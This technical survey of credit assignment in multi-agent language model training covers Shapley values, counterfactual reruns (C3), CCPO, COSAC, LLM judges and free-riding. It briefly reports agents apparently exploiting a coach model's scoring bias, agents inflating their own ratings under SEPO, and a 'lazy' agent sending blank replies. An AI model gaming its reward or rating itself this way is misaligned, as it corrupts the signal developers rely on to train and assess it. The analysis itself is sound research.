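Agents' difference rewards do not always add up to the team reward. If two agents are redundant, meaning either one alone would have produced the right answer, removing one leaves the team's score at 1, so each agent's difference reward is 0. If both agents are indispensable, removing either one lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each agent's difference reward is 1 and the two sum to 2.

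Training does not require the agents' rewards to add up to the team's score, but dividing the credit for a result among the agents does. The usual tool for dividing credit is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. An agent's Shapley value is the change in score when it joins the team, averaged over all possible orders in which the agents could join.

| | Score with agent 1 alone | Score with agent 2 alone | Score with both | Removal credit of each | Shapley value of each |
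|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant agents | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Indispensable agents | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |

If the two agents are redundant, whichever joins first is credited with 1 and the other with 0. If both are indispensable, whichever joins second gets the 1. Each agent joins first in half the orders, so its Shapley value, the average over those orders, is ½ in both cases. These values add up to the team's score, but a developer can't tell from them whether dropping one agent would leave the score unchanged, as with redundant agents, or reduce it to 0, as with indispensable ones.

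No other single number solves the problem. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that one fixed number per agent can reproduce the score of every possible subgroup only if each agent adds the same amount whoever else is present. The password example fails this condition because agent 1 contributes 0 on its own and 1 alongside agent 2. An agent in a team of nine has 256 such contributions, one for each possible set of teammates, which is why the computation needed for exact Shapley values grows quickly with team size.

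Training on Shapley values can also change what is optimal. Suppose a writer hands its text to an editor that would succeed 50% of the time alone. The writer can produce a full answer, which is right 60% of the time unedited and 70% after editing. It can also produce notes, which work as an answer only 20% of the time but lead the editor to a right answer 90% of the time. Notes are better for the team, and removal credit is also higher for notes (0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4) than for a full answer (0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2). The Shapley value averages that credit with the writer's score alone, which gives (0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.3 for notes and (0.6 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.4 for a full answer. Training on it would push the writer toward text that works well without an editor.

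The distortion comes from scoring the writer in a team that does not exist. Ben-Gal and Tong show that it disappears for agents in the same layer if the calculation averages over what the missing agents would normally have written instead of deleting them. Every contribution then gives the same expected update as shared reward, and so does the Shapley value, which averages those contributions. If the calculation deletes agents, only the comparison between the full team and the team without agent i is guaranteed to give that expected update.

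### Where the noise comes from

Since valid signals share one expected update, the choice between them comes down to noise. Ben-Gal and Tong split the noise in an agent's update into three terms:

noise = floor + E[ w · (B − B*)² ] + E[ w · e² ]

Here w is the squared length of ∇ᵢ log pᵢ(text), B* is the best comparison, and e is the random error left in the signal once the texts of agent i and its parallel teammates are fixed. The floor comes from variation in the agent's own writing, and no choice of B removes it. The middle term grows as B moves away from B*. The last term covers randomness in the router or later agents, and any error the estimate introduces.

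The best comparison, B*, is the average team reward over agent i's possible texts, given what its parallel teammates wrote, with more weight on texts that produce longer gradients. This is close to the comparison in substitution credit. In the planner example, B* is 0.8. Raw shared reward subtracts nothing, so its squared distance from B* is 0.64. Removal credit subtracts 0.6, for a squared distance of 0.04, and substitution credit subtracts 0.8, which equals B*.

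This example makes raw shared reward look worse than it is in practice, because most training methods already subtract the average score of a group of attempts at the same question, which in this case is also about 0.8. For a planner that acts first in a chain, subtracting the group average provides nearly all the benefit of a substitution comparison. Removal credit may even add noise here. The chance of success without a plan is the same for every attempt at a question, so it cancels when training subtracts the group average, but the random error from the extra runs used to estimate it remains.

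Agents that work in parallel stand to gain more from difference rewards, because these can subtract the score that the teammates' particular texts would have received in each attempt without the agent's own text. A group average cannot do this.

Ben-Gal and Tong measured the three terms in routed pools of three agents that answered grade-school mathematics questions. Each agent was a copy of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, with its own role prompt and adapter. A learned router picked one answer, and only that answer's grade was available for training. Removal credit depends on how the other answers would have scored, so they predicted those scores and corrected the predictions with the observed grades. They report each signal's mean squared update relative to that of shared reward, so a value below 1 means less noise.

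| Signal | After 25 updates | After 150 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Exact removal credit, with every answer graded | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Estimated removal credit | 1.90 | 15.4 |
| Hybrid signal | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Exact removal credit was much less noisy than shared reward, but the usable estimate became 15 times noisier because its correction divides by the probability that the router picks an answer. By the end of training, the router had strong preferences, and that probability could fall to 1%. When the router picked such an unlikely answer, the correction could multiply the prediction's error by almost 100. For the agent that the router picked most often, the estimate was 39 times as noisy as shared reward.

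A common remedy is to set a minimum for the probability in the denominator. But if the prediction is wrong, this can make the comparison depend on the agent's own text, and the equal-update guarantee may fail. Ben-Gal and Tong instead dropped the division from the comparison. Their hybrid signal predicts whether an answer is right from the share of other answers to the same question that reach the same number. It no longer measures removal credit correctly, but it leaves the expected update unchanged and was less noisy than shared reward. This advantage depended on the quality of the prediction. When the learned model replaced the agreement count, the hybrid became slightly noisier than shared reward, at 1.10.

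### Training runs with three and nine agents

Lower noise should allow faster learning because it permits larger steps. For plain gradient ascent on a smooth objective, Ben-Gal and Tong give the largest step size that is sure to raise the team's expected score. This limit is inversely proportional to the mean squared update. In eight small simulated systems, they compared shared reward with five other signals that have the same expected update. Learning was faster with the less noisy signal in 36 of the 40 comparisons.

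The advantage did not appear with three language model agents. Ben-Gal and Tong committed their predictions to a code repository, then trained seven teams on each signal for 500 updates. Average accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points with shared reward, 3.4 with estimated removal credit and 3.3 with the hybrid, but these differences could be due to chance. All four of their predictions about these runs were wrong, including the main one, which was that the hybrid would beat the noisier removal estimate.

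After only five teams, the hybrid led the removal estimate by 2.9 points (p = 0.007), but the lead disappeared after two more teams, which had been planned in advance. In one of those two, an agent training on the hybrid signal stopped finishing its answers properly, and its accuracy fell from 54% to 22% in the second half of the run.

Shared reward was only about 1.4 times as noisy as the hybrid in these teams, which may have been too small a difference to matter. The gap widens with team size. For one of the roles, when the router picked at random, the noise in estimated removal credit was 0.41 times that of shared reward with three agents, 0.15 times with six and 0.09 times with nine. A random router also limits the size of the correction, because it is equally likely to pick any answer.

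Ben-Gal and Tong therefore ran a second registered experiment with nine agents and a random router. Three agents stayed untrained. The other six were three copies each of two roles. Within each role, one copy trained on shared reward, one on estimated removal credit and one on winner-take-all. The copies received the same picked answers and grades, so differences in luck between teams did not affect the comparison.

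Over 15 teams at three learning rates, the copy trained on removal credit beat the shared-reward copy in 24 of 30 comparisons (p = 0.000075). Removal credit also tolerated twice the learning rate. At 2 · 10⁻⁵, 4 of 10 shared-reward copies ended more than five points below their untrained accuracy, compared with none of the removal-credit copies. Shared reward did best at 10⁻⁵. With each signal at its best rate, removal credit gained 5.5 points more than shared reward, but the size of the benefit is uncertain (95% interval: 0.1 to 20 points).

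Removal credit beat winner-take-all in 21 of 30 comparisons (p = 0.071), which fell short of the registered threshold. The random router removed winner-take-all's bias, which helped that method in this test.

Two of the eleven predictions registered for the noise measurements also failed. One concerned the bias of winner-take-all, which was not distinguishable from chance in the data. The other concerned a technical check on one agent, whose token probabilities differed more than expected between writing a text and rescoring it. In an earlier study with GRPO's standardization, three of five predictions failed, including the prediction that signals with a higher signal-to-noise ratio would train faster. None of the signals in that study differed reliably from shared reward.

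The nine-agent result is good evidence that less noise speeds up learning when a team is large, but the conditions were favorable. The agents never read one another's work, and the router picked at random, which developers have little reason to do in a deployed system. Ben-Gal and Tong also measured noise under a router that prefers answers on which several agents agree, and with nine agents, removal credit still had only 0.16 to 0.20 times the noise of shared reward. With the learned router and six agents, the ratio rose from 0.18 early in training to 0.93 by the end, when the router had become confident. They did not train large teams under either of these routers.

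## Measuring what one agent contributed to a text pipeline

To measure what one message contributed, a developer has to sample a few alternatives, because the agent could have written too many to list, and then run or estimate what the team would have done with each. Zhang distinguishes eight levels at which a method can assign credit, from the whole team down to a single token, and identifies the message as one of the two least studied.

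### Rerunning the team from one message

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, start from a difference between text and the physical world. Nobody can put a robot team back exactly where it was a minute ago, but a program can restore a transcript to any earlier point and let the team carry on from there. Their method, C3 (credit assignment by counterfactual continuation), does this in four steps:

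1. The program restores the transcript to the point just before the message it is evaluating.
2. The agent writes n alternative messages from exactly the same input, and the program inserts each one in turn.
3. After each alternative, the later agents run to the end c times, and the grader scores every final answer. The average of those scores is the alternative's value, Q.
4. The program compares each alternative with the others:

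credit of message j = Qⱼ − average Q of the other alternatives

For each problem, Chen and colleagues sample two plans from a planner, then four solutions to each plan from a solver. They use the same eight graded answers for both agents. For example, plan A might lead to three right answers out of four and plan B to one.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Credit for the plan | +0.5 | −0.5 |
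| Credit for each right solution | +0.33 | +1 |
| Credit for each wrong solution | −1 | −0.33 |

The correct solution to plan B earns +1 because the other three solutions all failed. If training used the shared reward minus the group average of 0.5, that solution and plan B would both have received +0.5 in that run. C3 instead credits the solver for succeeding despite a weak plan and lowers the probability of plan B.

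This method measures substitution credit by running the comparison instead of predicting its result. Chen and colleagues prove that the credit is right on average, meaning that its expected value equals the message's true value minus the average value of what the agent would write at that point. The remaining error comes from the limited number of alternatives and continuations.

### What the transcript has to contain

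The proof requires the restored transcript to determine the probabilities of everything that happens next. Chen and colleagues express this condition as "the trace is the state". The condition holds when every agent's input consists of the task, fixed instructions and earlier messages, as in all of their experiments.

If a pipeline uses tools, the transcript has to include each tool's inputs, outputs, version and side effects, along with the contents of any memory and every decision about which agent acts next. If a component varies at random, such as a search tool that returns slightly different results each time, the program can draw new results for each continuation. This adds noise but keeps the credit correct on average.

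The guarantee fails when the system has hidden state. For example, an agent might reserve the last room in a hotel before the program restores the transcript to test a different message. The reservation still exists, so the alternative message may score low because the room is already taken. Running more continuations would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Chen and colleagues treat any system as having hidden state unless its developer can show otherwise. A developer can sometimes solve the problem by restoring a copy of the files or database together with the text, but nobody can return a live market to its earlier state or make a customer forget an email they have read.

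### Accuracy in short and long chains

To test C3's accuracy, Chen and colleagues had a planner and a solver work on mathematics problems. Both were Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with no further training for this test. At each of 100 planning steps, they took four alternative plans and ran 16 fresh continuations from each to produce a reference ranking. They compared other rankings with it using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

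With four continuations per plan, C3 reached a correlation of 0.69 with the reference. A second set of 16 continuations reached only 0.73, so C3 was already close to the limit of what could be confirmed with this reference. A critic trained on 400 planning steps to predict each plan's value reached 0.29, and training it on two or four times as much data did not close the gap. The critic was a small text encoder, so a much larger model might still predict plan values well. A critic also needs no reruns once it is trained, an advantage that the correlation doesn't measure.

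The random error in C3's credit follows a simple formula. If σ² is the variance of the score after a given message, the variance of the error for a fixed set of alternatives is

σ² · n / (c · (n − 1))

The formula for the predicted error does not include the number of agents. In six workflows with between 2 and 10 messages, the observed error was 0.90 to 1.07 times the predicted error. But a small error helps only if the alternatives differ by more than the error. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured reliability by splitting the continuations into two halves, ranking the alternatives with each half, and correlating the two rankings. They did this for the first message of each workflow, with four alternatives and four continuations of each.

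| Workflow | Reliability | Variance of the alternatives' true values | Variance of the error in each measured value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent chain | 0.64 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| Two agents, two turns each | 0.46 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 0.28 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| Three-agent chain | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Five-agent chain | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| Ten-agent chain | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

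At the first step of the ten-agent chain, the two halves of the data ranked the alternatives in unrelated orders. The error was roughly twice as large as in the two-agent chain, but the main change was that the alternatives differed much less in their chances of success. The standard deviation of those chances fell from about 28 percentage points across plans in the two-agent chain to about 5 points across the first agent's messages in the ten-agent chain.

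Averaging away the error takes much more computation in long pipelines. Given the variances in the table, matching the two-agent chain's signal-to-error ratio would take around 200 continuations of each alternative instead of four. Each continuation reruns nine agents, so crediting one opening message on one question would require several thousand new messages. Training on the four-continuation estimate instead would mostly push the first agent in random directions, and dividing the credits by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, would enlarge those pushes. Shared reward has the same difficulty, because a 5-point effect is hard to detect amid the random variation from all ten agents.

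The opening agent in that chain was a "Reader" that only restated the problem, so its messages probably didn't vary much in quality. A ten-agent chain that opened with an important decision could have a much stronger signal. The workflow in which two agents took two turns each was more reliable than the three-agent chain even though it had more messages, so length alone doesn't determine reliability. Chen and colleagues did not report reliability for the later steps of the long chains.

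### What C3 added in training

Chen and colleagues then trained the planner and solver with three methods, giving each method eight graded answers per problem. C3 reached 82.8% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run that run's score relative to its group, reached 74.5%, and MAPPO, which uses a trained critic, reached 69.3%. These figures are averages over five training runs. The gap between C3 and MAGRPO is far larger than chance would explain, but the two did not differ reliably on three other mathematics tests.

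The size of the MATH500 gap depends on the limit of 512 tokens per message. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained team scored 88.5%, C3 raised this to 89.5%, and MAGRPO scored 89.0% before its training broke down and its score fell to 1.9%. Much of the 8-point advantage under the short limit may therefore come from learning to finish an answer within the limit. Chen and colleagues trained only one team per method with the longer limit, so MAGRPO's collapse could be due to chance.

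C3 also took less computation than the other two methods. Two plans with four solutions each make ten messages, compared with sixteen for eight separate runs, and with the longer limit C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO. This reduction depends on using the same graded answers for both agents. A full tree with two alternatives at every step would need 1,024 graded answers for a ten-agent chain. A developer could instead credit only some of the steps, or treat each step separately, but dividing eight runs among five steps leaves some steps with no second alternative to compare.

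### Removing the Thinker

Li and colleagues use a simpler comparison in their method, counterfactual credit policy optimization (CCPO). For each question, they run the Thinker and the Solver together several times, then run the Solver alone the same number of times. The Thinker's raw credit is the score of a joint run minus the score of a solo run. Each joint run requires one additional Solver answer and one additional grade, but the program does not need to restore a transcript.

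The same comparison doesn't work for the Solver, because a team without a Solver gives no answer. Li and colleagues train the Solver on a weighted mix of the joint score and the solo score, with more weight on the joint score if the Thinker has helped in the past. The solo score comes from a separate attempt, so it doesn't measure the quality of the text the Solver wrote after reading the Thinker's message and only adds noise when used to train on that text.

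With GRPO training, CCPO scored higher than shared reward on MATH500 for all four base models, but its results on other mathematics tests were mixed.

| Base model | MATH500, shared reward | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared reward | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

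The gains on MATH500 are between 1.0 and 2.2 points, or 5 to 11 questions out of 500. AMC23 is a much smaller test where each question is worth 2.5 points, so the 12.5-point loss with Qwen2.5 7B is five questions. CCPO also scored below shared reward on a set of Chinese university-entrance questions with two of the four models. Each figure comes from a single training run, and CCPO used more computing power than shared reward. A fair test would give shared reward the same amount of computing power, such as by training on more attempts per question.

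Li and colleagues also removed the Thinker from three of the trained teams. Accuracy on MATH500 fell by 4.6 points with Qwen2.5 1.5B, 1.4 with Llama and 1.6 with Qwen2.5 7B. The Solvers evidently still used what the Thinkers wrote, but in two of the teams the second agent added very little.

### The value of an agent and the value of its message

Chen and colleagues object that CCPO measures the wrong thing. Deleting a message changes the later agents' input to something they would never normally see, so the comparison puts a price on the agent's presence rather than on what it wrote. The objection follows from splitting removal credit into two parts. Let Q(m) be the team's expected score with message m, V the average over the messages that the agent would normally write, and Q(none) the score without the agent:

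Q(m) − Q(none) = [ Q(m) − V ] + [ V − Q(none) ]

The first bracket is substitution credit, which depends on the message. The second is an offset that is the same for every message the agent might write at that point. More runs measure the offset more precisely but do not remove it.

The offset can distort comparisons between agents. Take a weak plan from one run and a good check from another:

| | Score with this message | Average for this agent | Score without the agent | Removal credit | Substitution credit |
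|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak plan | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| Good check | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.78 | +0.07 | +0.05 |

Removal credit ranks the weak plan above the good check because the team depends heavily on having some plan. This ranking would mislead a developer looking for the message that went wrong. The same figures would help a developer decide which agent to drop, since the team would lose 20 points on average without the planner and only 2 without the checker.

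Training compares each agent's messages only with that agent's own alternatives, and the offset shifts the credit of all of them equally. It therefore drops out of the average update, like any baseline that does not depend on the agent's text. Chen and colleagues note that the offset leaves the order of the alternatives unchanged. It does matter if a developer keeps only the messages with positive credit and trains the agent to imitate them, because the weak plan would then pass the filter under removal credit but fail it under substitution credit.

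To measure the offset in practice, Chen and colleagues removed the first agent from a three-agent chain on 150 questions. They looked separately at 52 questions where the first message strongly influenced the final answer and the sampled alternatives scored differently. The offset averaged only +0.02 on these questions, but ranged from −0.08 to +0.19 for the middle half of them. Some of this spread is sampling error, because they estimated the team's normal score from just 16 runs per question. Replacing the message with a fixed placeholder instead of deleting it made no detectable difference.

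A message may also change what later agents write without changing whether they are right. *COSAC* and C3 count this effect only if it changes the score, whereas *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes ways to measure this influence and use it to assign credit more finely.

### Estimating credit without extra grades

Reruns are expensive when the grader is a person, a laboratory test or a large model. *COSAC* reduces this cost by learning from the grades that the team has already received. It treats the team's expected score as a sum of separate contributions:

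expected G ≈ φ₁(message 1) + φ₂(message 2) + … + φ_K(message K)

The method first sorts each agent's messages into a few categories, because no two messages are likely to be identical. For multiple-choice questions, the category is the answer the agent picked. For code, a small text encoder groups messages with similar content. A regression over a batch of graded runs then estimates each category's contribution, φ.

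An early message also affects what later agents write. *COSAC* therefore has the later agents write several new continuations and uses the regression to predict each continuation's score. An agent's credit is the predicted score given its message, minus the predicted score given only what it had read before writing. This credit includes the message's own contribution and its effect through later agents. Computing it requires generating extra text but no extra grading.

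In one run on a science question, the four agents answered "air", "water", "water" and "air", and "air" was right. Shared reward gave all four an advantage of −0.016. *COSAC* gave them +0.040, −0.109, −0.109 and +0.138, so the agents that answered correctly got positive advantages and the others got negative ones.

The main test on science questions varied how much the team reward depended on agreement. One version of the reward was the fraction of agents with the right answer. Another, correct consensus, was the fraction of agents who gave the most common answer if that answer was right, and zero otherwise. A third was the average of the two. In each version, all agents trained for the same team reward, even when it was based on individual correctness. The table gives the average reward during training.

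| Team reward | Shared reward | *COSAC* | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct consensus | 0.663 | 0.721 | 0.564 |
| Half of each | 0.689 | 0.747 | 0.629 |
| Fraction of agents correct | 0.738 | 0.757 | 0.615 |

*COSAC*'s lead over shared reward was smallest, and within the margin of error, when the reward was the fraction of agents that answered correctly. This is surprising because that fraction is a sum of separate contributions, while correct consensus is not. The benefit seems to come from separating one agent's effect from chance variation in its teammates' answers, even when a sum only approximates the reward. The test measured how fast the agents learned each of ten questions, one at a time, not their accuracy on new questions.

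C3 came last under all three rewards, in contrast to its results with two agents. Each method got about the same number of grades, and C3 had to use most of them on reruns. It had only two original runs per update, with one rerun for each of the four agents in each run, while the other methods had eight original runs. C3 is therefore a poor choice when grades are scarce and the team has more than a few agents. Chen and colleagues also limited the number of graded runs, but only two agents shared them.

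A second experiment trained a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finalizer to write short programs. *COSAC*'s average reward over training was 0.948, against 0.867 for shared reward (p = 0.051). One of the ten tasks, converting degrees to radians, accounted for 81% of the gain. Of the other nine, *COSAC* did better on three, tied on two and did worse on four. It also used a learning rate four times as high, to make up for its smaller advantage values.

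A sum of separate contributions fails when the value of one agent's choice depends on another's. Suppose a planner specifies distances in miles or kilometers, and a coder's program works only if it expects the same unit. Miles and kilometers are equally good for the coder when averaged over the planner's choices, so the sum assigns no credit to either.

*COSAC* includes a small game with this structure, in which two agents score +1 if their choices are both odd or both even and −1 otherwise. When the regression included only separate contributions, COSAC's average shortfall from the best possible score was 0.144, worse than the 0.104 of shared reward. Adding a term for every pair of choices reduced the shortfall to 0.084. But the number of terms grows quickly. Ten agents with eight categories each have 2,880 possible pairs, and the regression needs enough graded runs to estimate them. If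 the regression leaves out an interaction that matters, training may favor the wrong messages. C3 and correctly computed removal credit do not have this risk.

### Credit judged by a language model

A developer can also ask a language model who contributed what. In LLM-MCA, as Zhang describes it, a model reads the full history of all the agents and assesses each one's credit. The model replaces the trained critic used in older methods such as COMA. A related method, QLLM, has a model write a short program that computes the credits. Neither method reruns the team, so the result depends on whether the model can infer causes from a single transcript. The model may credit a clear, sensible plan even if the solver ignored it.

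*Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (Li, Ren and Yan, 2026) introduces MAPPA, a method that grades individual actions instead of agents. A large model called the coach gives every action a score from 0 to 10. The coach sees the agent's role, the agent's input, the action, and any output or error messages from tools. If one agent fails to save a file and the next agent reports that the file is missing, the coach can give the first agent the low score. The agents can therefore learn from runs in which the whole team fails, whereas a shared reward of 0 for every attempt would provide no training signal.

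A three-agent team of Qwen3-4B models trained this way improved from 49.2% to 66.7% on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, and a team of smaller models improved from 24.2% to 29.2%. These gains are relative to the untrained teams, so they don't show that the coach's scores work better than shared reward. They are probably also too high, because each final figure is the best of repeated evaluations on the same 30 problems.

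On data-analysis tasks, the coach's scores averaged 0.5 to 1.8 points higher for predicting a number than for predicting a category. As training continued, success on number tasks held at 87.5%, while success on category tasks fell from 56.2% back to its starting level of 43.8%. Li, Ren and Yan suspect that the agents learned to exploit the coach's preference. But the agents did not choose their tasks, so no message could change how much this preference added to a score. The preference adds noise to training without favoring any message on average. Agents can learn to exploit a bias that depends on what they write, such as higher scores for longer explanations. The decline on category tasks may have another cause, or it may be due to chance, since there were only six test tasks.

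*Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) uses a language model to rank pairs of situations from each agent's point of view, then turns the rankings into a score for every situation. Each agent receives the change in score from one situation to the next as a reward. This limits the harm from the model's mistakes, because an agent that moves from a poor situation to a good one and back gains nothing overall and so cannot collect a mistaken bonus repeatedly. The experiments used simulated environments rather than text pipelines. A compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B still made enough ranking errors to weaken training when it judged each pair only once.

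SEPO (self-evaluated credit policy optimization) bases the bonus on the ratings that the Thinker and the Solver give themselves and each other. This takes much less compute than CCPO because the Solver doesn't have to be run again.

The weakness is that an agent may influence its own rating. Suppose the team is right with probability p, whatever ratings the agents give. With SEPO's default weight of 0.2, raising one agent's share of the ratings by d then changes its expected reward by 0.2 · d · p for right answers and −0.2 · d · (1 − p) for wrong ones, a net change of 0.2 · d · (2p − 1). If the agents are also trained on the rating text they generate, training will favor higher self-ratings on questions the team usually gets right and lower ones on questions it usually gets wrong, regardless of who contributed.

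SEPO's results were mixed. With GSPO, a variant of GRPO, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 59.2% on MATH500 under both SEPO and CCPO, compared with 57.8% under shared reward. On AMC23, the same model scored 35.0% under SEPO and 42.5% under both CCPO and shared reward. With the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3, SEPO equaled shared reward on MATH500, and CCPO scored 2.6 points lower. These results also came from single runs.

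In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose combining reruns with a judge. After a successful run, they would rerun the team with different agents replaced by a stand-in, calculate each agent's Shapley value, and have a judge divide that value among the agent's messages. After a failure, the judge would look for the first error and reward later attempts to repair it. Some methods for single models treat everything after the first error as wrong, which in a team would penalize an agent that noticed the mistake. Yang and colleagues prove some properties of the resulting scores but report no experiments.

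A developer who relies on a judge can check it against reruns on a small sample. The test in which the trained critic had a correlation of 0.29 works for any method that ranks alternative messages, if the developer can restore the pipeline's state.

### Reruns, costs and assumptions

| Method | What it reruns | Added cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | All later agents, after each alternative message | Graded continuations for every message that receives credit, partly offset by reusing earlier text | The transcript records everything that affects what happens next, or the program can draw it afresh |
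| CCPO | The Solver, from the question alone | One more answer and grade per joint run | The rest of the team can answer without the removed agent |
| *COSAC* | Later agents, without grading their results | Extra text and a regression | The categories capture what matters, and the regression includes the important interactions |
| SEPO | Nothing | Two short ratings from each agent | The agents' ratings reflect their contributions |
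| LLM-MCA | Nothing | A model reads each full history | The model can infer each agent's effect from one transcript |
| MAPPA | Nothing | One call to a large model per action | The coach's scores reflect how much each action helps the team |
| Proposal by Yang and colleagues | The team with different agents replaced | Up to eight versions of a three-agent team, plus a judge's labels | The stand-in is a fair comparison, and the judge labels messages correctly |

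## Free-riding

Economists use "free-riding" to mean shirking, where a worker holds back because effort is burdensome and teammates share what it produces. In research on trained language model teams, the word often refers to a "lazy" agent, whose messages have almost no effect on the result, whether or not writing them saves the agent any effort. The remedies differ because a better payoff can stop a worker from shirking but won't fix a training formula that has made an agent lazy.

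### Shirking when the team splits its output

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz described the problem in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972). When two men lift cargo into a truck together, an employer can weigh the load but can't tell from the weight how much each man lifted. A man who slackens therefore bears only part of the loss. Alchian and Demsetz proposed a monitor who watches the workers and keeps whatever remains after paying them, which gives the monitor a reason to watch carefully.

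*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) examines what payment rules can achieve. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) restates the model, in which each agent cares only about its own effort and pay, and pay can depend only on the team's total output.

Suppose two workers each decide whether to make an effort that adds 0.5 to output but lowers the worker's own payoff by 0.3. The table shows each worker's resulting payoff.

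| | Both work | Only worker 1 works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Equal split: worker 1 | 0.2 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Equal split: worker 2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Full output to each: worker 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Full output to each: worker 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |

When two workers split the output equally, effort adds 0.25 to a worker's reward but takes 0.3 from its payoff. Each therefore does better by shirking, whatever the other does, and both end up with 0 instead of the 0.2 each would get if both worked. If each receives the full output, effort adds 0.5 to its reward, which is more than the 0.3 it loses, so both work.

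Paying each of two workers the full output of 1.0 costs 2.0. An owner can recover the extra 1.0 by charging each worker 0.5 to join the team. The fee is the same whether or not a worker makes an effort, so it doesn't affect the decision to make one.

The conflict holds for any smooth payment rule. Let x be the output and sᵢ(x) the pay of worker i. If worker i's effort adds a little to output, the worker receives the fraction sᵢ′ of the addition. Everyone works the efficient amount only if sᵢ′ is 1 for every worker. But if the payments always add up to the output, the fractions add up to 1, so they cannot all be 1 when there are two or more workers. Holmstrom concluded that someone outside the team should run a scheme in which the payments do not always add up to the output, which gives firms with outside owners an advantage over partnerships.

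### What a shared reward pays

Training with a shared reward already gives every agent the full reward. A developer can give five agents a score of 1 each without needing five times the money, because the score is only a number in the training update. Like a joining fee, subtracting a baseline changes how much an agent receives without changing which messages earn the highest reward.

The argument that shared reward causes free-riding is nevertheless common. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) applies it to a team of software agents that share one success metric, while the compute each agent uses for inference counts against that agent alone. According to the paper, the implementation agent can gain by reasoning less and relying on its teammates. Zhang also lists free-riding among the failures of shared reward. The free-riding argument has four premises.

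Over many runs, an agent whose messages affect the team score G receives a higher average reward when those messages are good. The premise that an agent collects the reward whatever it does is therefore false for such an agent, although it holds in a single run where a teammate makes up for a bad message.

With shared reward, each agent trains on its full effect on G, however large the team is. The argument also depends on an agent's share of the benefit shrinking as the team grows, which happens only when the team splits its output. The noise around each agent's effect does grow with the team, and this lets an agent's behavior drift but does not favor idleness over work.

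The free-riding argument also assumes that effort reduces the agent's own reward. Inference costs the developer money, but that cost doesn't affect training unless the reward includes it. Suppose a developer deducts 0.3 from an agent's reward for writing a long message that raises the expected team score by 0.5. If the agent receives the full team reward, it gains 0.2 on net, so training still favors the message. If the developer also splits the team reward equally between two agents, the message earns the agent only 0.25, which is less than the penalty, so training discourages it and the partnership problem returns.

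A private penalty can distort training even without the division. Suppose a planner lowers its own penalty by 0.05 by leaving steps out of its plan, and the extra tokens the solver needs to work them out raise the solver's penalty by 0.2. If the answer is equally likely to be right, training favors the shorter plan even though the team's total penalty is higher. Penalizing every agent for the team's total token use removes this distortion. Zarov and colleagues applied time pressure to the whole team in a similar way, by ending each run at a deadline and training every agent on the reward earned by then.

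Finally, the argument assumes that each agent acts to increase its own payoff. This can be true without any selfish motive, because training favors text that raises the score attached to it. But training can favor idleness for this reason only if the score rewards the agent for saving its own effort. If the team reward G is undivided, an agent stops contributing only when its work adds less to G than the effort subtracts from its score, or when it can shift that effort to others.

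Zarov and colleagues trained teams of up to nine agents on a shared reward, and the agents did not become visibly idle. The share of team runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% early in training to about 60% near the end. The share with at least one peer review rose from 40% to 67%. Longer runs may explain part of this growth, since the time limit rose from two hours to just over five, which gave agents more chances to offer help. But agents also used more tokens per hour of activity to write and read reviews, up from 900 to 2,900, and longer runs do not explain that increase as easily.

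These figures count offers and reviews, not their effect on the result. The training also penalized teams for hiring fewer specialists than their budget allowed, so some specialists may have had little useful work to do. The results show that cooperation can grow under a common reward, but they don't rule out lazy agents within the teams.

### A reasoning agent that faded

The ReMA system (Wan et al., 2025) provides evidence of a lazy agent. A meta-thinking agent plans and monitors the solution to a mathematics problem, and a reasoning agent carries out the steps. They take turns until the meta-thinking agent ends the exchange. Both use the same weights with different prompts, and every turn in a run receives the same advantage, based on the final answer.

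In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhiwei Zhang, Xiaomin Li and colleagues describe a ReMA team that had to count the arrangements of the letters in "ELLIPSE". The meta-thinking agent did the whole calculation, overlooked the repeated E and got 2,520 instead of 1,260. The reasoning agent first returned a blank message and then repeated the wrong number.

To measure this behavior, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one message so that it couldn't use that message when writing the next. They used KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to compare the model's predictions for the next message with and without the block. A small difference meant the blocked message had little influence.

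Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During ReMA training of a 7-billion-parameter model, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly, then fell to nearly zero, while the meta-thinking agent's influence grew. Instructions to avoid empty or trivial replies narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The measure captures influence on the next message, which can differ from usefulness. If a checker confirms a correct solution, its message may change nothing in that run, even though the checker would have prevented an error in another. The blank replies are stronger evidence of laziness because they contain no work that a later agent could use.

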